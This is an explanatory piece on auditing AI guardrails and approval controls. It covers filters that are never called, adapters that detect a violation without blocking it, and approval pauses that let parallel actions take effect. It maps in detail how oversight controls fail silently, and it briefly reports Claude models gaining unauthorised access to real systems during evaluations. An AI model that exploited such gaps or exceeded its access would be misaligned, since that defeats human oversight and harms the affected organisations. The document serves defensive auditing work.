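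Path-based testing can miss faults that appear only occasionally, for instance when two processes finish in the wrong order. A single successful run is weak evidence that no such fault exists, so the auditor needs repeated runs on each path and a separate bound for each. Path-based testing is also limited to the paths somebody has listed. A sample of ordinary traffic is still useful because it may take a path that nobody knew about.

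### Ran, did not run, unknown

An audit should use three verdicts, because a pass-or-fail report can't properly represent a control that no case required or a counter that failed its positive control. An opportunity with an entry record counts as "ran". An opportunity without one counts as "did not run" if the counter works on that path and the records are complete. The verdict is "unknown" if the evidence can't settle the question or if the control had no opportunities.

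Unknown results have to stay in the denominator. If a control ran on 190 of 200 opportunities and the other 10 are unknown, its coverage is between 95% and 100%. Leaving out the 10 would raise the reported figure to 100%. Bhardwaj and colleagues made this mistake with gates that could return "incapacity" when they could not judge a piece of work. In one measurement, 84 of 233 test cases got this result, and excluding these hard cases made the rate of wrongly accepted work look perfect.

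The opposite danger is that "unknown" becomes a convenient label for failure. In all 84 cases the work was empty or malformed, and the gates should have rejected it. Bhardwaj and colleagues now allow "incapacity" only when the call to the gate was malformed or one of the gate's own files is missing or unreadable. An execution audit needs a similarly narrow rule. If the counter works and the records are complete, a missing entry counts as a skip, even if nobody can explain it yet.

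An unknown result can also look like an ordinary one in a log. In another case from Bhardwaj and colleagues, an agent's program exited on every attempt without doing anything, because the surrounding software withheld a setting it needed. In the log, the agent appeared to have used all four attempts on every run without succeeding, so a reader could not tell whether it had tried and failed or never started.

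In the robot software from Conner and colleagues, an auditing program checks each generated controller before use for faults such as dead ends and cycles that never reach the goal. If time runs out before the program reaches a verdict, it reports the audit as incomplete and the result as unknown. One confirmed fault is enough to reject the controller, but a clean verdict requires a complete search. Likewise, one confirmed skip proves that a pipeline can bypass its control, but a claim of full coverage needs evidence for every opportunity.

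An incomplete audit does not stop their pipeline. Later stages can still build the controller for engineers to inspect or test, and the warning stays attached to the final result. This is reasonable during development but riskier in an automated release process, where a program may publish the next version before anyone reads the warning. The log-checking tool in *Bounded Loops* is stricter: it exits with an error when it cannot complete a check, which would normally stop an automated build.

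Every audit in the case studies by Conner and colleagues finished in time, so none received the "incomplete" status. Conner and colleagues recommend that deployment policy reject an unknown result unless a designer explicitly accepts it, but their pipeline currently has no setting to enforce this.

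## How can a control be in the code and never run?

A function runs only when another part of the program calls it. Developers can write a filter, test it and describe it in the documentation without ever creating that call. The examples below are two lines of pseudocode each and use the shop's refund assistant. Several of the real faults beside them come from the agent system that researchers examined in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*

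### Nobody registered it

Many pipelines keep a list of controls and call each one in turn. To register a control, a developer adds it to the list.

```
define output_filter(reply): ...
reply_filters = []
```

The first line creates the filter. The second creates an empty list of the filters that the pipeline applies before it sends a reply. The pipeline therefore applies no filters and sends the reply without an error. The filter's own tests still pass. In the audited system, one module contained a working routine for learning its weights from data, but nothing called it, so the module kept using fixed weights.

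Some frameworks reject a guardrail with an empty list of checks, but they may not do so when the program creates it. According to Pydantic, which makes a framework for building agents, such a guardrail raises an error the first time it runs. For an output guardrail, that is when the agent produces its final output. A test that only started the program would miss the mistake.

### Its only caller never loads

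```
refund_rules.py:   run_before_tools(tool_call_check)
main.py:           import reply_rules
```

The first file registers the check, but the program starts from `main.py`, which never loads that file. Anyone who searches the code for the check will find the line that registers it and may reasonably conclude that it is connected. Two of the 25 modules in the audited system had this fault because their only caller was a file that the program never imported.

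To find the fault by reading the code, an auditor has to trace the callers back to where the program starts, and the conclusion covers only the code the auditor has. The researchers acknowledge that a script outside the repository could call a module that looked unused, although the repository itself contained no such script. Counting calls in the deployed system avoids this problem.

### A setting or a missing package switches it off

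```
if settings.get("filter_replies", default=False):
    reply = output_filter(reply)
```

If nobody adds `filter_replies` to the live system's settings, the default applies and replies go out unfiltered. The developers' tests will still pass if the setting is on in their own copy.

A missing package can have a similar effect. When an optional package was absent, the audited system used random numbers in place of learned representations of text. Another module was not connected to anything that could carry out its actions, but it reported every action as a success. A counter on such a substitute would show full coverage, so the auditor should also record which version of a component ran.

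Settings outside the pipeline can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the evaluation environment's internet connection to a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

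Designers may also switch a control off on purpose. In March 2018, a Volvo test car driven by Uber's experimental software struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Volvo had fitted the car with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both worked when a person drove the car but turned off automatically whenever Uber's software took over.

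Volvo and Uber had two reasons for turning off Volvo's systems. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. But the NTSB found that Uber had not fully replaced the capabilities of Volvo's systems, which removed a layer of redundancy and increased the risk of testing on public roads.

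Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. With Volvo's emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. These results may be optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause, rather than the inactive emergency braking. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed.

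Volvo's braking would have passed any test with a human driver, but that test would not have shown whether the braking ran while Uber's software was driving, as it was during the crash. The module that normally logs the activity of Volvo's driver-assistance systems recorded nothing about them on the crash trip, because they were off. After the crash, Uber made the warning and the braking available while its own software was driving.

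### Its condition can never be true

```
risk = 0.5
if risk > 0.8: hold_for_approval(refund)
```

A developer might write 0.5 as a placeholder until the shop has a real risk score, then forget to replace it. The approval check is loaded and has a caller, but no refund can reach it. The audited system had nearly the same fault. One module used a fixed correlation of 0.5, so its branch for low correlations never ran in 300 trials.

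Mismatched names can also make a condition impossible to meet. Another module looked for stored patterns in its input, but two of the patterns used names that never appeared in any input. Neither pattern matched any of 200,000 random inputs. That result alone shows only, with 95% confidence, that the match rate is below about 0.0015%. Reading the code shows that the rate must be zero, because the two patterns have no names in common with the inputs.

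A control may also have a sensible condition but come too late in the sequence. The language-model gate in the shipping system, for example, never received a case because an earlier layer had decided them all.

### The pipeline swallows an error

```
try: output_filter = load_filter("reply_rules")
except: output_filter = approve_everything
```

If the first line raises an error, the second line runs and replaces the missing filter with a function that approves every reply. The pipeline fails open without leaving a message, and the real filter's execution count is zero.

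One module in the audited system called a function that was missing from another module. The first module used a fallback on every call instead of stopping.

Pipelines often handle a guardrail that crashes differently from one that finds a violation. For example, OpenAI's guardrails library has a setting that raises an exception when a guardrail fails to execute properly, but the setting doesn't affect what happens when a guardrail finds a violation. An auditor who has tested only violations therefore doesn't know what the pipeline does when a guardrail crashes. The auditor can find out by making the guardrail's own model or database unavailable in a test environment and checking whether replies still go out.

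A swallowed failure is harder to notice if the pipeline substitutes a plausible number for the missing result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives a fictional example, Case A. The paper proposes that independent auditors question AI researchers about work the researchers are responsible for, much of which AI may have written. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, generated the case and the authors edited it, so it is not evidence of how often the fault occurs.

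In Case A, a program trains models with many settings, scores each run and automatically passes the best model to a queue that other teams use. The score combines accuracy, results on a set of regression tests and a safety-filter score. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team's leader answers that the program leaves it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague opens the code and finds that the program instead replaces any missing metric with the median of the completed runs.

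Suppose, to simplify, that the score is the average of accuracy and safety. Three completed runs score 70 and 90, 74 and 80, and 80 and 60 on accuracy and safety, so their averages are 80, 77 and 70. A fourth run scores 84 on accuracy and stops before the safety test. It receives the median safety score of 80 and wins with an average of 82. The other teams then receive a model that was never tested for safety but has a normal-looking safety score.

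Nobody at the fictional meeting knows whether this has ever happened. The team had reviewed every change to the code, and its automated tests were passing. Comparing the number of completed safety tests with the number of runs would have revealed the gap, as it did in Jeon's release gate.

Bodkin and colleagues also have some evidence that reviewers are paying less attention to code. They studied public code repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI development. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understood less, and the study did not look for disconnected controls. Still, a reviewer has to read carefully to catch a missing registration or a silent fallback.

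### It guards one entrance and the run uses another

```
customer_chat:    input_filter, then model
customer_email:   model
```

The shop attached its input filter to the chat window. It later began accepting refund requests by email, and those emails go straight to the model. The filter has worked on every chat message, but it never runs on the emails.

In a pipeline with several agents, each agent can be a separate entry point. The Agents SDK is OpenAI's kit for building agents that can hand work to one another, and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* cautions that guardrails attached to agents do not run everywhere. The rules are as follows, with some exceptions from OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide to the kit's JavaScript version.

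| Type of guardrail | When it runs | When it does not run |
|---|---|---|
| Input | For the first agent in the chain | For an agent that receives the work later |
| Output | For the agent that produces the final output | For agents earlier in the chain |
| Tool | On calls to the function tool that has the guardrail | On hosted tools, or built-in tools for using a computer, running commands and editing files |

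Suppose the shop has a reception agent that hands refund requests to a refund agent. A developer might attach the input filter to the refund agent because that agent handles the money. The filter would never run on a request that came through reception, because the refund agent was not first in the chain. Likewise, an output filter on the reception agent would not run when the refund agent wrote the reply.

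OpenAI documents this behaviour, so it is a design choice. Input guardrails are meant to check the user's message, which only the first agent receives directly. But the auditor shouldn't use the kit's rules to define an opportunity. If the shop wants a check on every request that reaches the refund agent, each handoff to that agent is an opportunity. An auditor who counted only the first agent's messages would report full coverage of a rule that the shop never intended.

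When one agent manages others, OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect. If the shop attached its tool-call check to the refund tool instead of the main agent, the check would also cover the sub-agents' 49 unchecked calls, as long as the sub-agents used the same tool and not a copy without the check. Similarly, a run pauses for human approval even if the tool call comes after a handoff or from an agent nested inside another.

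Tool guardrails also have gaps. The kit presents a handoff to the model as a tool call, but according to OpenAI, it processes the handoff separately, so tool guardrails don't apply to it. A developer can also turn an agent into a tool for another agent, but the function that does this doesn't directly offer tool-guardrail options.

Controls don't automatically carry over between products. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a feature called Auto-review, but OpenAI warns that applications built with the Agents SDK do not inherit it. Developers who have seen the feature work in Codex could easily assume that their own applications have it too.

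### The 25-module audit

Many of the real faults above came from one system. Its documentation advertises 25 modules named after ideas from cognitive science, such as theory of mind and causal reasoning. Few of them are safety controls, but *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* examines whether the named computation takes place and whether its result can affect anything, and both questions also matter for controls.

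AI agents that could read the code but not change it answered four questions about each module, citing line numbers:

1. What does it compute?
2. Is it a real algorithm, a table of rules, a simple heuristic with a grander name, a stub, or a name with no matching computation?
3. Does its value reach any output?
4. What side effects does it have?

For 18 of the 25 modules, the answer to the third question was no. Four others contributed only decorative text or unused metadata. One performed real calculations, but the program discarded the results. Another falsely reported that its actions had succeeded, and the last called the language model but didn't use seven results it had already computed. None of the 25 affected which steps the program took next.

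Asking the fourth question revealed that a disconnected module, a supposed memory system, still reset the random-number generator that the whole program shared. This changed the behaviour of other modules in every test run. Leaving an unused control in place can therefore cause problems beyond false confidence.

A value that reaches no output does not imply that the module never ran. The researchers identify three kinds of idle wiring, which they had not found in earlier work on unused code:

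- **Connected but never called.** A "thalamic filter", named after a part of the brain that relays signals, held connections to four other modules. When the researchers ran it, it called them 0 times. Emergency signals triggered a "constitution check" 0 times as well.
- **Called but inert.** A method for broadcasting messages consisted of a single instruction to do nothing.
- **Called but blind to content.** A module that was supposed to score the contents of other modules gave the same score, 0.3867, to 200 different sets of contents.

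Judging by its name, the constitution check is the closest thing in the study to a safety control, and a developer who saw it in the code could easily believe that emergencies received special handling. The researchers confirmed the first of the three kinds by finding an execution count of zero, so the preprint is wrong to say at one point that profiling cannot detect any of them. The claim does hold for the other two, which run on every call without doing their job.

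### Testing the verdicts and repairing two modules

The researchers then tested 11 of the modules, plus one from a second system, by changing inputs or internal values and measuring the effects. They wrote down their predictions before each of the 12 experiments. Of the 61 predictions, 53 were correct, 5 were wrong, 2 were partly resolved and 1 was too ambiguously worded to judge.

This success rate is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had already read the code, where they say most of the verdicts were visible. The experiments mainly added measurements. They also tested the verdicts reached by reading the code, and no module that had looked dead there turned out to work when the researchers ran it.

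Two repairs showed that some of the modules contained useful algorithms that were connected incorrectly. The first repair was to a planner that could not solve the example in its own documentation. Among other faults, it compared the accumulated cost of a plan with a limit on the number of steps. The planner solved 1 of 36 test tasks as shipped, 23 after the researchers fixed four faults, and all 36 after a fifth fix. Their prediction that the first round of fixes would be enough was one of five they got wrong.

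The second was a controller that calculated an adjustment and then discarded it. The researchers had predicted that connecting the adjustment would not help. Multiplying the output by it cut the error on a test task by 52%, from 2.61 to 1.26, although adding it to the output made the error slightly worse. The 52% comes from a single training run, on a task the researchers had chosen to suit the mechanism.

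Other modules had no working implementation to reconnect. The causal-reasoning module identified the direction of cause and effect correctly 50% of the time on balanced test data, which is no better than chance, and the researchers concluded that only a new implementation would fix it. Similarly, registering a disconnected filter may take one line, but it helps only if the filter works. Registering a stub raises the execution count without protecting anyone.

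The researchers did not repair the thalamic filter. They expect that kind of rewiring to be easy, but they base this prediction on reading the code. Anyone who reconnects a control after months of disuse should test it as if it were new, because nobody has seen how it behaves on live traffic.

The study has substantial limits. It examines one repository in depth and does not identify it publicly. The researchers didn't choose the repository at random, so the result of 18 out of 25 can't be used to estimate how common disconnected modules are elsewhere. The 14 verdicts that the researchers did not test depend on AI readers of unknown reliability, although anyone with access to the code can easily recheck them using the cited line numbers. The researchers also revised the plan for the controller experiment twice after seeing pilot data, which weakens the claim that the plan was fixed in advance.

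### A lookup that covered two of four cases

The second system was better documented, and every file mentioned in its documentation existed. It had 41 modules named after theories of consciousness. The researchers tested only its main feature, a score for how strongly the system's parts work together as a whole.

Such a score can come out positive by chance, so the developers had built a significance check. It shuffles the recorded history to destroy any real connection between the parts, recalculates the score and compares the two scores. The check worked when the researchers ran it directly, giving random noise an integration value of 0.000 and strongly connected parts values between 0.84 and 0.91.

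The live program never used it in their tests. Before running the check, the program had to look up the history of whichever group of components had been selected. There were four possible groups, and the lookup contained two. In simplified form, the fault was:

```
history = histories.get(selected_group)
if history is missing: return
```

The selected group was one of the two missing ones, so the function returned without running the check or raising an error. The program then treated any score above zero as significant, so it labelled random noise, which scored between 0.42 and 0.46, as an integrated system. The code already had a warning about this fallback in a comment.

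A developer who tested one of the two listed groups would have seen the check run correctly. An auditor could have found the gap by testing each of the four groups or by comparing the number of scores with the number of completed checks. The researchers believe the repair requires only the missing entry and enough computing time for the shuffles, but they did not carry it out. They also ran the system on ordinary processors instead of the Apple chips it was designed for. On those chips, the program might select a different group. The lookup would still have the gap, but the group selected would determine whether it affected a particular run.

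## How can a control run and still fail to stop anything?

When the auditor sent a £600 refund through the shop's approval check, the count could be 1 and the refund could still go out. Three faults can produce this result. The check may have received the wrong evidence, such as a refund amount of zero because the real amount had moved to another field. It may have returned a decision to hold the refund, but nothing in the pipeline acted on it. Or it may have returned that decision after the refund system had already paid. All three faults produce the same count but need different repairs.

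Before looking for a fault, the auditor needs to know what the control was meant to do. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a preprint on guardrails for multi-agent systems, describes software that can allow an event, give the agent feedback to help it correct itself, pause for a person's confirmation, or block the event. The feedback is not meant to stop anything, so an auditor who treated every flag without a block as a fault would report working controls as faulty.

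A control can run and raise a flag but still fail to stop the run if the flag isn't set to end it. In an experiment in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), also a preprint, attacks succeeded in 48.3% of runs when flags had no effect and in 10.8% when a flag was set to end the run.

### The match that blocked nothing

The clearest example of a disconnected decision is the NeMo Guardrails fault that Liao reproduced, in which a detector found a forbidden pattern but the output still went through. In the affected versions, a filter returned a result, and a separate function called an output mapping translated that result into a decision to allow or block the text. The pattern detector had no output mapping, so its result didn't block the output.

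NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping*, a page of documentation from the toolkit's developer, describes the fallback for filters without a mapping. In pseudocode, it is:

```
function should_block(result):
    if result is true or false:   return (result is false)
    if result is a number:        return (result < 0.5)
    return false
```

According to NVIDIA, the pattern detector returns a record that includes the text and a field called `is_match`. A record is neither a true-or-false value nor a number, so the function reaches its last line and allows the text, even when `is_match` is true. This probably explains the fault, although the link is inferred from the documentation. The repair was a mapping that blocks the text whenever `is_match` is true.

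Ordinary use would not have revealed the problem, because harmless text went through as it should. Tests that called the detector directly got correct answers, and an execution counter would have shown full coverage. A different mistake would have been much easier to notice. If a detector returned `true` for unsafe text, the same fallback would treat `true` as "allowed" and `false` as "block", so the pipeline would reject harmless replies.

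NVIDIA has since removed the fallback. According to NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*, a filter must now return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the text, and the software no longer infers a decision from other kinds of result. Code that still supplies an output mapping raises an error. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list related changes in the same version, 0.24.0. For example, the software now reports an error when it can't parse a content-safety model's answer, instead of treating the check as successful.

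The new design still allows a disconnected decision, because the filter only returns the decision, and a separate script, called a flow, has to read it and stop the reply. A developer who writes a custom flow without that step would recreate the original fault. NVIDIA also notes that transform decisions don't apply when the pipeline streams its output, sending each reply piece by piece as the model writes it. If the shop's filter removes card numbers by transforming the text, turning on streaming would leave the numbers in the replies even though the filter's decisions were correct.

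### Checking what the control saw and what happened next

To confirm faults of this kind, Liao uses a canary contract, a before-and-after test with five fields. The NeMo case fills them as follows.

| Field | Purpose | NeMo case |
|---|---|---|
| Version pair | Identifies the software just before and just after the repair | The detector without and with its output mapping |
| Boundary | Establishes that the control was already meant to act here | Text with a forbidden pattern should not go out |
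| Canary | Places a known marker only where the repair made a difference | Text that matches a forbidden pattern |
| Visibility check | Tests whether the control saw the marker | It did |
| Decision check | Tests whether the intended action followed | Only in the repaired version |

The boundary field prevents an auditor from reporting a missing feature as a fault when nobody had promised that feature. The evidence of intent was an existing test in eight of Liao's 18 cases, a discussion among developers in five, the configuration or documentation in four, and the control's behaviour on an equivalent path in one.

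The canary's position matters more than its wording. Suppose a framework adds a new request format, and the auditor puts the canary in both the old text field and the new one. The control will find the canary in the old field, so the test will pass even if the control can't read the new format. Putting the canary only in the new field tests whether the control can read it there.

The last two fields are separate because a control can fail to receive the evidence, or receive it and fail to act on it. If the canary never reached the control, developers need to repair the path that carries the evidence. If it reached the control and nothing happened, they need to connect the control's result to the action. A test that checked only the final output would fail in both cases without showing which repair to make, while a test that checked only the detector would have passed the faulty version of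 NeMo Guardrails.

The visibility check also keeps the auditor from crediting the control when another filter or the model itself stopped the output.

An auditor who only wants to know whether the current version works can leave out the version pair and use the other four fields. Comparing versions helps prove that a particular change fixed a particular fault, which Liao needed to do for every case.

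### Eighteen confirmed failures

Liao searched public code repositories for repairs to safety controls and reproduced the versions before and after each promising repair. Liao counted a case only if the control's code ran in the older version but missed the canary or failed to act on it, and the newer version fixed this. Liao excluded software that crashed visibly or stopped the request when the control failed, because neither failure is silent.

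The result was 18 confirmed cases in 11 project groups. Four are in LiteLLM, software that passes requests to different model providers, and no other project has more than three. Twelve cases are in Python code and six are in other languages. Liao sorts the cases into four families by which assumption failed first.

| Family | Failed assumption | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The evidence is attached to the object the control reads | A policy checker found a forbidden tool call inside a larger message, but only the outer message had the "pending" label, so the checker discarded the match | 5 |
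| Adapter | A positive result leads to the action | NeMo Guardrails found a match but didn't block the text | 5 |
| Authority | The control reads the field that determines what happens | A text field looks harmless while the structured record names a forbidden tool | 4 |
| Surface | The evidence exists before the control looks | The software adds images or streamed text after the control has inspected the request | 4 |

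In adapter failures, and in some of the others, the detector's output is correct but has no effect. A more accurate detector wouldn't fix any of the 18 cases, because the detector was not what failed.

Fourteen of the 18 cases reached an enforcement boundary, a point where the control was supposed to change what the software did. In five of these, content that the repaired version blocked, filtered or rewrote went through unchanged. In three, a tool call or a routing step went past a point where the software should have stopped, for example to ask a person. In the other six, a configured control, limit or rule update didn't take effect. The remaining four cases were less direct. Three kept evidence from a verifier or a safety prompt, and one hid evidence from a monitoring channel.

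Liao reproduced a faulty version and a repaired one in each case, but never an earlier working one, so these results don't show that updates broke controls that used to work. In eight cases, the fault was in a newly supported kind of request, so the control may never have covered such requests.

Liao also compared full canary contracts with weaker tests on five cases. The software's ordinary functional tests passed in all five despite the faults. Checking only whether the control detected the canary missed the faults in NeMo Guardrails and Haystack, another framework for building pipelines, because both faults came after detection. The full contracts exposed the faults in all five cases. But Liao wrote the contracts for faults that developers had already found and repaired, so the comparison doesn't show how well such tests would find unknown faults.

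The collection also doesn't show how common these faults are, because Liao chose cases that were feasible to reproduce. The method depends on a fault having been repaired, so it can't detect one that nobody has noticed. Liao confirmed no cases in a random batch of 55 merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project has accepted).

Liao later set the selection rule in advance and applied it to 300 recent closed pull requests, of which 186 had been merged. A search for relevant terms found 27 candidates. Liao excluded 23, was still trying to reproduce three, and confirmed one new case. Dividing one by 300 would not give a failure rate either, because the search may have missed some repairs and the count leaves out every fault that had not been repaired.

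### Four promises about stopping

A control can check the right evidence, produce the right result and be connected to the action, yet finish too late to stop it. Some developers accept this to make a system faster. NVIDIA warns that when NeMo Guardrails streams a reply, objectionable text may reach the user before the filter's error message does, and leaves the application to handle it.

*Stop Means Stop*, a preprint by Sajjad Khan, examines controls whose whole purpose is timing: approval pauses, cancellation and time limits. Khan identifies four promises that their names and documentation imply:

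- **Approval:** no action that needs approval takes effect between the pause and the decision.
- **Rejection:** a rejected action never takes effect.
- **Resumption:** when the run continues after a pause, no action happens twice.
- **Cancellation:** once the software reports that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, none of its actions take effect afterwards.

Khan accepts that no framework formally specifies these promises, and that a developer might consider some of the behaviour intentional, but claims that people who use the controls will reasonably expect more than they get. For example, the documentation of LangGraph, a framework for building agents as a graph of steps, describes the pause as stopping the execution of the graph. A reader could easily take this to mean all of its branches.

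For these promises, an action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back. Preparing a refund request during an approval pause doesn't break a promise, but sending the request does.

### Testing the promises without a model

Khan tested the promises with small programs that contained no language model. Each program used ordinary functions as the steps of a run and logged each action when it took effect. Khan defined a violation before running each test, so each result was yes or no. Leaving out the model removed random variation and showed that any violation came from the framework.

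The tests covered six frameworks: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. In five of the six, an action on one branch took effect while another branch was waiting for approval. CrewAI was the exception, but only because it has no approval step before a tool runs and asks for human feedback afterwards. Two of the five are versions of LangGraph, so the result covers four independent designs.

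A control can run and still fail to stop an action when the assistant works on several jobs in parallel. For example, a customer of the shop might ask for a £600 refund and for their account to be closed. The assistant may start both jobs at once on separate branches. The approval pause stops only the refund branch, so the other branch closes the account. If the manager then rejects the refund because the customer should receive a replacement instead, the account will already be closed.

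Khan mapped the limits of this fault by running 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval pause. LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds, and every branch that is ready runs in the same round. The actions fell into these groups:

| Position of the action | Took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| On a parallel branch, in the same round as the pause | 577 of 577 |
| On a parallel branch, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
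| After the pause on the same path | 0 of 363 |

The pause therefore stopped everything except the round already under way. A faster manager couldn't have prevented those 577 actions, because the round finishes before the software can accept a decision. In a separate test, Khan varied the pause from 0 to 2 seconds, and the action took effect during the pause every time.

The results for the other promises were more mixed. When a run resumed after a pause, both versions of LangGraph restarted the whole step, so an action placed before the pause in that step happened again. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's kit avoided this by keeping a record of completed work. After a cancellation, all six frameworks let at least one kind of tool finish its action. In Python, this happened with tools that ran on a separate thread, which the framework couldn't interrupt.

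OpenAI's kit handles one of these situations well. A developer who tries to set a time limit on a tool that the kit can't interrupt gets an error while building the pipeline, rather than finding out when a refund goes out after the deadline. This suggests at least some of the failures are avoidable.

In Khan's tests, Temporal, an engine that records completed work so that long-running programs can survive crashes, fixed only part of the problem. It didn't repeat completed actions after a restart, but actions on parallel branches still took effect while one branch waited for approval. Khan does not count this as a broken promise, because Temporal's documentation never implies that one waiting branch will pause the others.

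### How often live models trigger the fault

A framework can let a parallel action through only if the model's plan includes one. Khan therefore ran four models through LangGraph, 300 times each, on three tasks chosen because they tended to produce such plans. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model.

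In each of the 215 runs, the model had requested the consequential action and a harmless lookup together. The fault occurred in every run where a model did this, as expected from the tests without a model. With GPT-4o, the same three tasks produced 121 violations in 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 in 300 on the JavaScript version of LangGraph.

Khan's test workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel one. If the pause had been directly before the action on the same path, LangGraph would presumably have held the action, as it did for all 363 such actions in the random workflows. The 215 violations therefore show what happens when a developer expects a pause to cover the whole run, not that an approval step fails to hold the action behind it.

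Khan found no such fault in ordinary episodes of τ-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service conversations. GPT-4o and Claude usually looked up information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Across 431 turns with tool calls, 71 groups of calls included an action that would need approval, and none of those 71 also included a harmless lookup.

However, GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 groups, whereas Claude never did. If only one of those changes needed approval, the others could take effect during the pause. In another test, with five tasks written to need two independent changes, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. In τ-bench, 39% of the retail tasks and 30% of the airline tasks need at least two consequential changes.

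Public bug reports provide little evidence of harm from this fault. Khan found 13 that described failures of stopping controls, including five about approvals on parallel branches. None of the five described an action taking effect while somebody was deciding. An operator might not notice such an action, so we can't tell from the lack of reports how often it happens.

This evidence supports testing for the fault but gives little indication of how often it occurs in live systems. The models usually make changes one at a time, but the frameworks don't enforce this.

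### Recording the order of events

The timeline below shows why an audit needs the order of events as well as the count. In both runs, the shop's assistant proposes a £600 refund and the manager approves it.

| Event | Working approval check | Late approval check |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes the refund | 14:00:00.0 | 14:00:00.0 |
| The approval check asks the manager | 14:00:00.1 | 14:00:00.1 |
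| The manager approves | 14:02:10.0 | 14:02:10.0 |
| The refund system receives the request | 14:02:10.2 | 14:00:00.2 |

Each event happened once in each run, so the counts are identical. The check has one opportunity and one invocation, and the refund has one approval. But in the second run, the money went out more than two minutes before the manager approved the refund, so the manager's answer made no difference.

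If the manager approves most refunds, the fault could stay hidden for a long time because the final records look correct. It becomes visible only when the manager rejects a refund that has already gone out. The auditor's positive control should therefore include a rejection, and the auditor should also check the order of events in approved cases.

Khan demonstrated the problem with a real web request to a local test server. The request reached the server 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection. A log that recorded only one request, one pause and one rejection would not have shown whether the rejection came in time.

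Timestamps from different computers can also be misleading. If the refund system's clock is one second ahead of the pipeline's, a request that arrived 512 milliseconds before the rejection will appear to have arrived 488 milliseconds after it. It is more reliable for the approval check to create a random identifier at each approval and for the refund request to include it. A request with the right identifier must have been sent after the approval, even if the clocks disagree.

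The auditor then needs one more rule when comparing the records:

```
for each refund the refund system received:
    approval = the approval for the same event_id
    if there is no approval:            report "no approval"
    if the refund came before it:       report "acted too early"
```

The rule should use the time the refund system received the request. If it used the refund tool's start time, it would wrongly report a tool that prepared its request during the pause but sent it only after approval.

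### A gate at the point of action

A framework that runs branches in parallel and pauses only the one awaiting approval can't guarantee that nothing else takes effect while approval is pending. It could guarantee this either by running the branches one at a time, which would be slower, or by running them in parallel and requiring permission for each action just before it takes effect.

Khan built a gate of the second kind, called SoundGate. It runs as a separate program outside the agent framework. Before a tool sends an email or makes a payment, a small wrapper around the tool asks the gate for permission, and the tool proceeds only if the gate answers "release". In simplified form, the gate works like this:

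```
function request_permission(run, action, needs_approval):
    if the gate has cancelled this run:        return "refuse"
    if it has already released this action:    return "refuse"
    if someone has rejected this action:       return "refuse"
    if needs_approval:                         return "hold"
    record the action as released
    return "release"
```

The refusals enforce the promises about cancellation, resumption and rejection, and the hold enforces the promise about approval. When a person approves a held action, the gate releases it unless the run has since been cancelled. Other branches can keep reading data and preparing work during the hold.

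The protection against repeated actions works only if each action keeps the same name, such as "refund for order 1042". If the software creates a new name when the run resumes, the gate will treat the same refund as a new action. It may then release a second payment or send the refund to a manager for approval again.

When Khan sent the consequential actions from the 1,200 live runs through the gate, none took effect during the pause. To see whether the gate also blocked legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench retail episodes with it and 20 without. All 20 changes the agent submitted to the gate went ahead, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. The gate approved each change automatically, so the test did not measure delays caused by human reviewers. Twenty changes are also too few to rule out occasional wrong refusals.

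Khan also used formal verification to prove that the four promises hold for a mathematical model of the gate's decision rules, then compared the model's behaviour with that of the real program. Testing and verification during development exposed two errors, one of which could have released the same action twice. The proof doesn't cover the surrounding software or the quality of a manager's decisions.

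If the gate is unavailable, the wrapper refuses the action, so the pipeline fails closed. This makes refunds depend on the gate being online. Khan considers that a reasonable tradeoff for irreversible actions, though it would be harder to justify for actions a shop can easily undo.

The guarantee depends on complete mediation, which means the gate must check every action before it takes effect. The wrapper is only 22 lines of Python, but developers still have to find every tool that needs one. If they miss the tool that closes accounts, it will run unchecked, even if the gate handles every refund correctly. Khan also tested operating-system restrictions that allowed tools to open network connections only to the gate. Under those restrictions, a tool without a wrapper failed with an error when it tried to reach an outside service.

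## Which actions never come before the control?

A control can log only the actions that reach it. In the shop's evaluation, the tool-call check's log would list the 291 calls it checked and omit the 49 unchecked calls that sub-agents made.

To find those 49 calls, the auditor needs a record from another system. Suppose the control approved 279 calls and blocked 12, and the systems behind the tools logged 328 requests. Matching requests to approvals leaves 328 − 279 = 49 requests that the control never checked. Adding the 12 blocked calls to the 328 requests gives all 340 opportunities. Coverage, the share of those opportunities that the control checked, is again 85.6%.

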